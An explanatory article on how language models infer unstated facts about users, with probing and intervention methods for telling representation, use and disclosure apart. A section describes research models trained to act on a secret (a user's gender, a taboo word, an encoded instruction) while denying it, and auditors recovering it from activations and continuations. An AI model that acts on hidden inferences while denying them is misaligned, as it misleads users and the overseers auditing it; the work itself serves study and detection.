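# Representing an inference versus acting on it or disclosing it in language models

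## How language models infer facts they were not told

A large language model, the kind of program used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work out facts that nobody gave it. Suppose a user writes that they have been tired for weeks and are struggling at netball practice, and asks what could be wrong. The chatbot suggests a blood test for low iron and asks whether the user's periods are heavy. It replies as if the user were a woman, although the user never stated their sex.

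The user's sex is a hidden fact in this exchange, meaning that the input does not state it but a reader can infer it from the input, earlier learning, or both. A model that has inferred such a fact might state it, use it in the answer without saying so, or do nothing with it. Safety researchers care about the difference because the same ability can let a model infer that its developers are testing it. They can try to prevent the inference, or allow it and limit what the model does and says with it. For either approach, it helps to know why a program that learned to continue text would infer anything about the person writing it.

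A similar effect to the tiredness case occurs with real users' text. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed each of 8,011 recorded conversations between people and chatbots before a set of medical questions and compared how two open models answered. The questions asked whether the user should seek medical attention for some symptom, and a doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. Both models still answered some questions differently for women and men. The researchers kept conversations in which users say who they are, so part of the difference may come from facts the users stated rather than facts the models inferred.

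### What happens when a model reads a text

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To write a reply, the program running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the list and those at earlier positions in the text to compute a result, which it adds to the list. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and it carries the results of early layers to later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they depend on the text being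 processed.

The weights are a separate set of numbers that determine what each layer computes. They are set during training and then stay the same from one user to the next. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that most netball players are women. The network has to use the current text to infer that a particular user is probably a woman, because the training data did not include that user. If it carries the inference at all, it does so in the activations.

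*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model combining a clue in the text with knowledge stored in its weights. A commenter complains about an intersection on the way to work where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the commenter in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Training can also produce an inference that stays in the weights. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), after further training only on distances between "City 50337" and known cities, a model could identify the city as Paris.

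Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. The model uses this text as input while it generates the rest, so an inference can pass through the chain of thought, where a person can see it. The model's layers can also make an inference that never appears in the text, and the model's output may even deny it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), for example, a secret-keeping model answered that it could not tell the user's gender.

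### Why prediction rewards inference

During training, the network reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The author's sex and home town affect which words come next, so a network that keeps track of them gets a lower loss, even if nobody has labeled them.

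Write *x* for the text so far, *w* for a possible next token and *h* for a value of the hidden fact. Then

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(w \mid h, x)$$

The predicted probability of the next token is the average of its probabilities under each possible value of the hidden fact, with each value weighted by how strongly the text so far supports it.

Say that an author lives in city A or city B, with even odds. The word "tram" has probability 0.02 in texts from A and 0.005 in texts from B. The author writes "tram". The probability of city A is now

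$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.005} = 0.8$$

The text may mention a harbour next, with probability 0.01 in A and 0.001 in B. A predictor that uses the tram as evidence gives this mention a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0082. A predictor that ignores the tram still gives A and B even odds, so its probability for the mention is 0.0055.

If the harbour comes up, the first predictor has a loss of 4.80 and the second has a loss of 5.20 (in natural logarithms). If it does not, the first predictor's loss is very slightly higher than the second's. Averaged over both outcomes, the first predictor's loss at this position is lower by only about 0.0006. But the city also changes the odds of street names, football clubs, complaints about the weather and many other things, and these small gains add up over a training run.

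The formula holds for any ideal predictor, whatever goes on inside it, so it doesn't show that a network represents the city. A network could arrive at 0.0082 just by learning that "harbour" is more common after "tram". That shortcut works perfectly for two words. When thousands of words depend on the city, learning a separate rule for every pair takes a lot of capacity, and a single running estimate of the city can replace all those rules. This is a reason to expect networks to keep such estimates, but confirming that they do requires examining their internals.

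### Hidden states in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside transformers trained on data for which they could calculate the ideal estimate exactly. A hidden Markov model, which is a simple random machine, generated the data. It moves among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move, with probabilities that depend on the state it is in. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens can keep a belief, meaning one probability for each hidden state, and revise it after each token *x*:

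$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief and η′ is the new one. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result to sum to one. The two cities are the simplest case. The belief starts at (0.5, 0.5), the word "tram" multiplies its entries by 0.02 and 0.005, and rescaling gives (0.8, 0.2). An author stays in one city, but the machine keeps changing state, so its observer has to keep revising its belief.

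The researchers trained transformers with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next token. The training data contained only tokens, not the machines' hidden states. The first machine had three states. After training, the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the last layer to the three probabilities of the ideal belief. Plotted in a triangle, this machine's ideal beliefs form a fractal, and the map recovered that fractal from the activations.

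The controls suggest that the fitting procedure did not create the fractal by itself. The fractal emerged gradually over training, and a map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief went with which input made the map send every point to the centre of the triangle.

Their second machine is more relevant to what a model may represent without disclosing. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to identical predictions for the next token. The trained network kept these beliefs apart, although it could have merged them without changing its next-token predictions. Distances between its internal encodings matched distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). Beliefs that agree about the next token can still disagree about a later one, so a network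 that merged them would predict later tokens less accurately. In this case no single layer contained the full belief, and the researchers could read it only from the activations of all the layers together.

These are toy systems, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Ordinary language would need far more hidden states than a residual stream has numbers, so a large model would have to compress its beliefs, and nobody knows what information it would keep. The study shows only that the beliefs can be read from the networks. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks revise them by anything like the formula. They suggest that a language model has to infer what sort of user it is reading, much as it infers any other hidden state. This remains a conjecture for large models, and the direct evidence on inferences about users comes from asking models to guess.

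### Personal attributes from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* drew wide attention to this ability. Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income, and asked nine models to infer these attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels. Its accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. After a commercial anonymisation tool removed the places it could detect, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right.

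Those numbers slightly overstate the models' ability to infer. The labels cover only what a careful person could work out from the profile, so they leave out people who revealed nothing. Some commenters had also stated the attribute outright. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran a stricter test. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and each user's age, gender and country from surveys and platform records. They removed messages in which users stated details such as their age, gender or religion, and gave the rest to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The table gives the model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false assignments, alongside the scores from always naming the most common group.

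| Attribute | Model | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The country score is weaker evidence of inference, since the filter did not target place names and a history in Portuguese already suggests Brazil. The gender score is harder to explain this way. The model's errors were also uneven. It took 165 of the 360 women for men, usually because they asked about technical subjects, and it correctly placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A stereotype such as linking technical subjects with men can lower the loss on average and still be wrong about a particular user.

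The best evidence on the strongest current models is about whether they can infer who wrote a text, rather than the writer's attributes. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public, and the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

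Language models rely heavily on stored knowledge to infer facts they were not told. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, correctly named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, but of under 2% of texts by authors it said it did not know at all. Extra reasoning helped most with authors who were only partly familiar to the model. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum increased accuracy from 8% to 38%.

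### What prediction does not reward

All of these researchers asked for the inference. A chatbot that answers a health question gets no such request, and the argument from prediction is weaker here than it may seem. Training rewards an inference to the extent that it lowers the loss. Inferring a fact therefore brings almost no reward if the fact barely changes the words that follow, however much it matters to the user, or if it matters only in rare texts. Developers also train chatbots with other rewards after the prediction stage, and the argument does not cover that training.

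Language models often fail to infer facts about people from what they write. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess seven attributes of a user from one of the conversations that Kearney and colleagues had used. It did better than always naming the most common group on only two attributes, English proficiency and gender, and the margin on gender was thin (58.6 against 49.8). *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result with social media posts. Claude guessed the author's race correctly 79% of the time, the same score it would have gotten by answering "White" every time.

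This is largely consistent with the high scores elsewhere, because Zaman and Garimella supplied whole histories, and Staab and colleagues scored only attributes that a human could find. A single conversation about coffee shops may contain very little evidence to infer from.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used three smaller models to measure how much the advice changed. Between the most different groups of users, at most two in 50 yes-or-no answers differed, and medical questions were among the least affected. The earlier study had counted statistically significant shifts in the probability of "yes", which can occur without changing the answer. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's group did.

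That makes the tiredness example hard to interpret. The model may have inferred from netball that the user was a woman and connected that to periods, or netball and periods may simply occur together in enough texts. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating these explanations. They wrote matched dialogues on the same topics, with or without cues such as slang or a festival, and then asked five models for film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted none. But a festival can also be the subject of a film, so even here a changed recommendation does not establish whether the model inferred anything about the user.

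## Representing, using, acting on and disclosing a fact

A changed film recommendation is hard to interpret because several things can happen between a clue in the prompt and a word in the reply. The network may infer that the tired netball player is a woman, but later layers may or may not use this inference. If they do, the reply may still be the same. Someone who sees only the reply may or may not be able to work out the user's sex from it.

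Four verbs keep these possibilities apart, and each has its own test:

- A model **represents** a fact if its activations carry the fact in a form that a reader of limited power can recover. Researchers test this by giving the activations to such a reader, often a small classifier called a probe, and checking its answers on new prompts.
- A model **uses** a represented fact if changing the representation changes what the network computes next. The test is to alter the activations partway through a run, without touching the prompt, and to compare the later layers. One way to do this is steering, which adds or removes a direction in the activations.
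- A model **acts on** a represented fact if changing the representation changes the output, whether or not the output mentions the fact. The intervention is the same, but researchers compare the probabilities of different replies.
- A model **discloses** a fact if someone who observes its outputs can learn the fact from them. This test doesn't involve the activations. It asks how much better an observer guesses the fact with the outputs than without them.

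Some researchers say that a network represents a fact only if the network also uses it. Defining representation and use separately makes it possible to describe a fact that a probe can read but that the network doesn't use.

Acting on a fact requires using it, since a representation can affect the output only through later computation. A model can use a fact without acting on it if one layer cancels what another has added. It can also appear to use a fact without acting on it if the test covers only the next token, because a belief may matter only for later tokens, as in Shai and colleagues' second toy network.

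A model can disclose a fact by stating it or by leaking it. It states the fact if its reply or chain of thought asserts it, for example by writing "as a woman, you need more iron". It leaks the fact if an observer can learn it from the pattern of answers, refusals or actions. For example, a reply that recommends 18 mg of iron a day leaks the user's sex, but only to someone who knows that the model usually recommends 8 mg to men.

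A model can act on a fact without disclosing it. The American retailer Target predicted from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant and advertised baby products to them. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) imagine a retailer that does the same but also sends these advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements. If it sends enough of them, pregnant customers are no more likely than others to receive one, so the list of recipients reveals nothing about who is pregnant. The program still predicts pregnancy and uses the prediction to choose advertisements. Datta and colleagues therefore look inside the program for an intermediate result that is strongly associated with the protected fact and has a causal effect on the output. A program with such a result represents the fact and acts on it, in the terms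 above.

A network can also disclose a fact without representing it. If a user's mention of netball leads the network directly to mention periods, an observer can infer from the reply that the user is probably a woman, even though the network never computed her sex.

### Why the reader has to be limited

The definition of "represent" mentions a reader of limited power because the usual measure of information assumes an unlimited one. Shannon's mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for an observer who can do any calculation. It obeys the data processing inequality, which holds for any function *t*:

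$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

A network computes its activations from the prompt, so they cannot contain more information about the user's sex than the prompt does. Measured by the amount of information, a network that works out the user's sex has gained nothing. This measure also cannot show where the inference happens, because the first layer receives the whole prompt and so has all the information that later layers have.

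*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what the observer can compute. Its example is a coded message intercepted from an enemy. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so in Shannon's sense the coded text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does. For a person who cannot break the code, only the plain text is useful.

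Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules available to the reader. Each rule *f* takes an input *x* and assigns a probability to each possible value of *Y*. It can also make a prediction with no input, written ∅. Xu and colleagues define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

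The first line is the lowest average loss the reader can reach with the input, measured with the same loss that language models are trained to reduce. The second line, the usable information, is how much the input lowers that loss. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Computation can make information usable. For example, a user might mention the month, which is either January or July, and the weather, which is either hot or cold. Hot weather in January or cold weather in July means that the user lives in the southern hemisphere, and the other two combinations mean the northern. If all four combinations are equally common, the prompt contains one bit of Shannon information about the hemisphere, because the month and weather together determine it.

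Another reader might give the month one score and the weather another, add them and convert the total into a probability. Neither January nor heat alone indicates the hemisphere, so this reader can do no better than answer 50% every time. Its loss is one bit with or without the prompt, so the usable information is zero. If a layer of the network codes January and heat as +1 and July and cold as −1, then multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 for the south and −1 for the north. The same reader can then get the hemisphere right every time from the product, which gives it one bit of usable information.

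Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because a new feature only makes existing information easier to use. Both descriptions are correct, since the inequality limits Shannon information and computation increases usable information.

A claim that a model represents a fact therefore depends on the choice of reader. If a probe finds nothing, the activations may still carry the fact in a form that this probe cannot read. A powerful reader, however, can make the inference itself. One that can multiply the two clues would find the hemisphere from the raw prompt, so its success on the activations would not show that the network had inferred it. A useful check is whether the same reader does better on the activations than on the raw prompt. The next section covers other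 flaws of probes.

Usable information is also an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure for a single case can be negative, which means that the reader would have done better to ignore the input. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about technical subjects, and a probe gives a probability of 0.2 that she is a woman, when it would have given 0.5 without her text. The usable information in her case is about −1.3 bits. A network carries an estimate of the fact, and a model can act on a wrong estimate just as it can on a right one.

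### Stored knowledge and active facts

A model's weights always store its general knowledge, but the model represents a particular user's sex only during a forward pass (one run of the text through the layers) whose activations encode it. A fact can remain in the weights through thousands of conversations without becoming active, and a monitor that reads the activations will not detect it in any of them.

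Researchers can easily confuse representing a fact with disclosing it when they measure what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and scored every answer in two ways. The external score used only the model's output probabilities. The internal score came from a linear classifier, trained on other questions and applied to the model's activations as it processed the question and the answer. For each question, they paired correct answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

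The internal score showed more knowledge than any external score for all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's open model Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases the researchers had to add the right answer to the list, and the activations were recorded while the model processed it. The result therefore suggests that the weights store enough information for the model to recognise the answer, but it does not show that the answer was active while the model was writing wrong ones.

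### A strict standard for not acting on a fact

Computer security has an exact definition of one thing having no effect on another. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, consider a machine that several people share. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the users. Write ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ for what user *u* sees after it, and *P*_G(*w*) for the same sequence without the commands of a group *G*. The group does not interfere with user *u* if, for every sequence *w*,

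$$[\![w]\!]_u=[\![P_G(w)]\!]_u$$

If a group *G* does not interfere with a user *u*, then whatever *G* does, *u* sees exactly what they would have seen if *G* had done nothing. For example, if the members of *G* create and edit a file, *u* will always get the message that no such file exists.

This property is called noninterference, but it does not directly apply to hidden facts. Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not cover a person who infers something unauthorised from information they are allowed to see. A chatbot is in that position, because it has to read the word "netball" to answer the question. Their definition involves deleting commands, and deleting the clue in the same way would also delete part of the user's question.

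The intervention on the activations gets around this problem by changing the inference and leaving the words alone. Let *r* be the representation of the fact, and let *r* ← *a* mean that the experimenter sets it to the value *a*. A model meets the strict standard for not acting on the fact if, for every prompt *x*, every output *y* and every pair of values *a* and *b*,

$$P(y\mid x,\,r\leftarrow a)=P(y\mid x,\,r\leftarrow b)$$

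Very few useful models would pass exactly, because a change in the probability of a single word is enough to fail. An experiment can cover only some of the prompts and has to tolerate small differences, so it is easier to show that a model acts on a fact than to rule this out. The result also depends on changing every copy of the fact and nothing else. If the direction that carries the user's sex also carries their sport, changing it may alter the reply because of the sport. And if the network keeps a second copy of the fact, changing only the first may leave the reply as it was.

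The standard does not prevent disclosure. A model could fully meet it and still ask the netball player about her periods, because the word "netball" is still in the prompt.

Datta and colleagues propose a similar standard for programs that make decisions about people. They argue that nobody can guarantee that a company with strong background knowledge can't infer a customer's pregnancy. They ask instead that its systems "simulate ignorance", either by not making the inference or by making it and keeping it from affecting decisions.

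### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of language model to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. Models like these, which researchers deliberately give a known property, are called model organisms. Researchers can use them to check a detection method against the right answer.

The researchers trained one User Gender model on answers that suit women and another on answers that suit men, so each learned to reply as if every user had the same sex. For example, when a user asks how much iron they need each day, the first model learned to say 18 mg and the second 8 mg. Each model was trained on about 500 such examples, and on 150 in which a user asks what their gender is and the model answers that it cannot determine it. The models' secret came from this training, whereas a chatbot that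 infers a user's sex from a mention of netball relies on clues in the user's text.

Each Taboo model learned to play a guessing game in which it gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so the model had to work it out from the hints. It also trained on examples of refusing to reveal the word when a user demanded it.

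The third kind of model received its secret in the prompt, which contained an ordinary question and a second instruction, such as to reply in the style of a telegram. The second instruction was written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The model learned to decode the instruction and follow it without revealing what it said. This is a good example of usable information, because the prompt contains the whole instruction, but a reader who cannot decode Base64 learns nothing from it until the network has decoded it.

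To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers tested whether they applied them to new questions:

- They gave the User Gender models 400 questions with two possible answers, one right for women and the other for men. One question asked which pair of sex chromosomes the user has.
- They had the Taboo models write hints, and GPT-4 rated how clearly each hint pointed to the secret word.
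- They gave the third model 20 encoded instructions that it had not seen in training, and another model rated how well it followed them.

For comparison, they ran the original models with the secret written openly in the prompt. These tests compare whole models or whole prompts, so they can show that the secret affects the answers, but not which activations carry it.

The researchers then told another language model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for and had it guess the secret from a single exchange. Some prompts were ordinary requests and others directly demanded the secret. In some runs the auditor also received information from the secret-keeping model's activations, such as the words they were closest to or descriptions of the active internal features. In others it used a continuation method, writing the opening of a text for the secret-keeping model to continue. The table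 shows the best result of each kind. The scores for Taboo and User Gender are percentages of correct guesses. The score for the encoded instruction runs from 0 to 100 and measures how close the best of five guesses came.

| Prompt | What the auditor had | Taboo | Encoded instruction | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Prompt and reply | 42 | 24 | 52 |
| Ordinary | The same, plus activations | 85 | 49 | 85 |
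| Direct demand | Prompt and reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Direct demand | The same, plus activations | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Direct demand | The same, plus a continuation method | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The User Gender results show the difference between representing and disclosing a fact most clearly. The researchers chose ordinary prompts for which the user's gender rarely matters, such as how to sit at a desk. The auditor guessed the user's gender no better than chance from the replies, but was right 85% of the time with the activations. With the same readings from the original model, it was right only 50% of the time, so the signal came from the secret-keeping models. These models represented the user's gender even when their replies gave almost no sign of it. The researchers didn't change the representation to test whether later layers used it in those replies.

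Almost no method recovered the secret word from the Taboo models when the prompt asked for it directly. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse without representing the secret word, so the word is in the activations only some of the time. A model has to represent "gold" to write a hint about gold, but it can refuse a request for the secret word just by recognising the type of request. A monitor that reads the activations only when someone asks about the secret could therefore miss it. The continuation methods also did poorly here, which the researchers attribute to training that had strongly suppressed one particular English word.

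In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested these readers on the same secret-keeping models, which faced direct demands for their secrets. The readers named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They scored 59 against 52 on the encoded instruction and 97% on User Gender. The activations behind some of the Taboo refusals therefore did carry the word, though the earlier methods had failed to find it.

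These numbers don't show how many of the remaining failures are refusals without the word and how many are mistakes by the reader. Karvonen and colleagues say that their readers often guess wrongly and answer even when they have little evidence. Training can also give a reader blind spots for specific concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies.

The continuation methods recovered the user's gender 98% of the time from models whose replies denied any knowledge of it. How much a model discloses therefore depends on what an observer can get it to write, and a model that reveals nothing in its ordinary replies may reveal almost everything when the observer can choose how its text begins.

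These secrets are artificial, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary models. In an early version, the researchers left unrelated conversations out of the training data for the Taboo and User Gender models. The secret then affected the activations so strongly that reading them worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models. The researchers fixed this by adding ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn about the secret, but each model still learned its secret in one short round of training.

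*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary models instead. Open models from Chinese developers often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they occasionally give correct ones, so they must have learned the facts. Several methods made the models answer truthfully more often, but none removed every false answer. The models judged whether their own answers were false almost as well as an uncensored model did, so a fact that a model withholds in one reply can evidently affect what it writes in another.

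### How answers add up

The auditors saw one exchange at a time. Someone who sees many replies can combine them, and even a weak tendency in each reply can then disclose a fact. For an observer who starts with some odds that the user is a woman, each answer multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{man})}$$

Suppose that the odds start even and that each answer the observer sees is 1.5 times as likely for a woman as for a man. After one answer the odds are 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the answers are independent, the odds after ten of them are

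$$1.5^{10}\approx 57.7$$

The odds are about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. None of the ten answers has to mention the user's sex, and a reviewer checking them one by one might not object to any.

The calculation assumes that all ten answers support the same conclusion, but in practice some will usually support the opposite one. Suppose the model has two possible answers and gives the first to 60% of women and 40% of men. The first answer multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by 1.5, and the second divides them by 1.5. Out of ten answers, a typical woman gets the first six times and the second four times, which leaves the odds at only 2.25 to 1. Reaching 58 to 1 would take about 50 answers on average. Leaks of this size matter most when a system answers the same person for months or an observer has access to its logs.

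Independence is also a strong assumption, because ten answers in one conversation may all rest on the same estimate of who the user is. If the model has wrongly taken a woman for a man, all ten will suggest a man, and the observer will grow more certain that she is one. The answers then disclose what the model inferred rather than the fact.

A statement discloses nothing when this ratio is 1. If a model tells every user that she is a woman, the statement is equally likely for women and men, so the odds do not move. The statement is true for about half of the users, but an observer cannot learn from it which half. Refusals follow the same rule, so if a model declines a question more often when a certain fact holds, a refusal shifts the odds towards that fact.

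How much a reply discloses also depends on whether the observer has the prompt. By the data processing inequality, an observer with the prompt, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could learn nothing new about the user from the reply. A real observer can, because the model has already made inferences that the observer hasn't. Someone skimming a long conversation may not know which city the user lives in until the chatbot recommends a local doctor.

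In each of the hard cases below, some of the four relations hold and others do not. The last column assumes that the rest of the reply does not reveal the fact.

| Case | Example | Represented | Used | Acted on | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represented but unused | A probe reads the user's sex from the activations, but changing it has no effect on later layers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Used but not visible in the output | One layer responds to the user's sex and a later layer cancels the effect | Yes | Yes | No | No |
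| Acted on but unstated | The model represents the user as a woman and recommends more iron without saying why | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaked, to an observer who knows what the model tells men |
| Leaked by refusal | The model infers that a user is under 18 and declines a question that it answers for adults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaked, to an observer who knows when the model refuses |
| Stated by guesswork | The model calls every user a woman | No | No | No | No, even when the statement is true |

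## What shows that a model represents a fact

When a probe correctly predicts a user's sex from a model's activations, the model may have inferred the user's sex, or the activations may record only a clue, such as a sport or a symptom, that the probe uses to predict it. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations. If they remove the information about sex and the model behaves differently, the model was probably relying on it. If they replace it with false information and the model makes the corresponding mistake, they have also shown what the information represented.

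### Reading the fact with a probe

To train a probe for the user's sex, researchers collect prompts from users whose sex they know. They run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. Call this list of numbers *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{woman}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

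Training the probe adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the known labels as well as possible. The language model stays the same. The researchers then test the probe on prompts that were not used in training.

Testing a linear probe on new prompts is essential because a layer of even a fairly small open model has about 4,000 numbers per token. With only a few hundred training prompts, the probe can almost always fit the training labels, even if the labels are random.

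A probe can be accurate on new prompts even when the network doesn't represent the fact being probed. Suppose the network represents which sport a user plays but infers nothing from it. A probe trained on thousands of users labelled by sex can learn that netball players are usually women and rugby players are usually men. It will then predict the sex of most new users correctly too.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The network cannot have encoded labels that someone has just made up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang subtract this score from the score on the real task:

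$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In the netball case, the control task would give each sport a random label. If the probe got 90% of users' sexes right and 88% of the random labels, its accuracy on sex would be very weak evidence that the network represents users' sex. If it got only 55% of the random labels right, memorising sports would be a much poorer explanation for that accuracy.

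Hewitt and Liang tested probes for grammatical categories on ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular designs had low selectivity. Probes on one layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the next, but much less selective. Choosing a layer by accuracy alone can therefore mislead researchers about where a network represents something.

The classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to score answers could also have learned facts during its own training, so they made sure that no person, book or company in the test questions had appeared in the training questions. They also trained the classifier mostly on questions that the model could answer, because the activations for other questions might contain nothing to learn from.

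Even a very accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was tested on 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 had no knowable answer. A linear probe at layer 15 separated the two groups with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the groups. Yet the model declined to answer only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were almost unrelated to whether a question could be answered.

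That probe may have detected something simpler than answerability. The answerable questions came from existing quiz collections and the unanswerable ones did not, so the two groups probably differ in style. The experiment also did not alter the activations, so it cannot show whether the model used the information for some other purpose.

### Removing the fact

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They trained a linear probe for a property and then deleted the direction it relied on. If *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, the deletion is

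$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

After one direction is deleted, a new probe may still find the property along another. The researchers trained a second probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property better than chance. They then ran the rest of the network on what was left. Deleting any direction does some damage, so they compared the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions.

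"Amnesic Probing" describes removing information about grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from the internal representations of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. A probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much BERT's performance dropped after that property was removed. Removing some easily read properties had little effect on the words BERT predicted.

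As with any change to the activations, deleting a direction may also remove other information, or it may leave a second copy of the fact, in this case one that linear probes cannot read. A later layer may also infer the fact again from the prompt. In the earlier example of the two hemispheres, deleting the product of month and weather would have little effect if a later layer could multiply the two again.

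Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a case where a model seems not to use information that a probe can read from it. They gave Minerva-7B, an open model trained on Italian and English, prompts containing false statements. A probe trained on 640 other prompts could read the truth from layer 10 with 77% accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction did not restore the correct answer in any case where the model had accepted the falsehood.

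Davide and Collovà conclude that the model does not rely on the information the probe reads, but their test is weak. If a network uses information about what is true, deleting it should make the network's answers worse, and a count of recovered answers would not measure this decline.

### Replacing the fact with a false one

Deleting a direction from a network's activations can show that the network depended on it, but not what the direction represented. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

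The last condition separates representing something from varying with it. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they can't misrepresent it. To test a network, researchers change its activations so that a probe reads the wrong value, then check whether the network behaves as if that value were true. For example, if a model recommends 18 mg of iron a day to a woman, changing "woman" to "man" in its activations should make it recommend 8 mg. If it produces nonsense instead, the direction they changed affects the output, but they haven't shown that it represents the user's sex.

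Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask a narrower question, which is when an internal state counts as a belief that some statement is true. They propose four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** On subjects that the model should know about, the statements it represents as true mostly are true.
- **Coherence.** The readings fit together. A model should not represent both "the user is a woman" and its negation as very probable.
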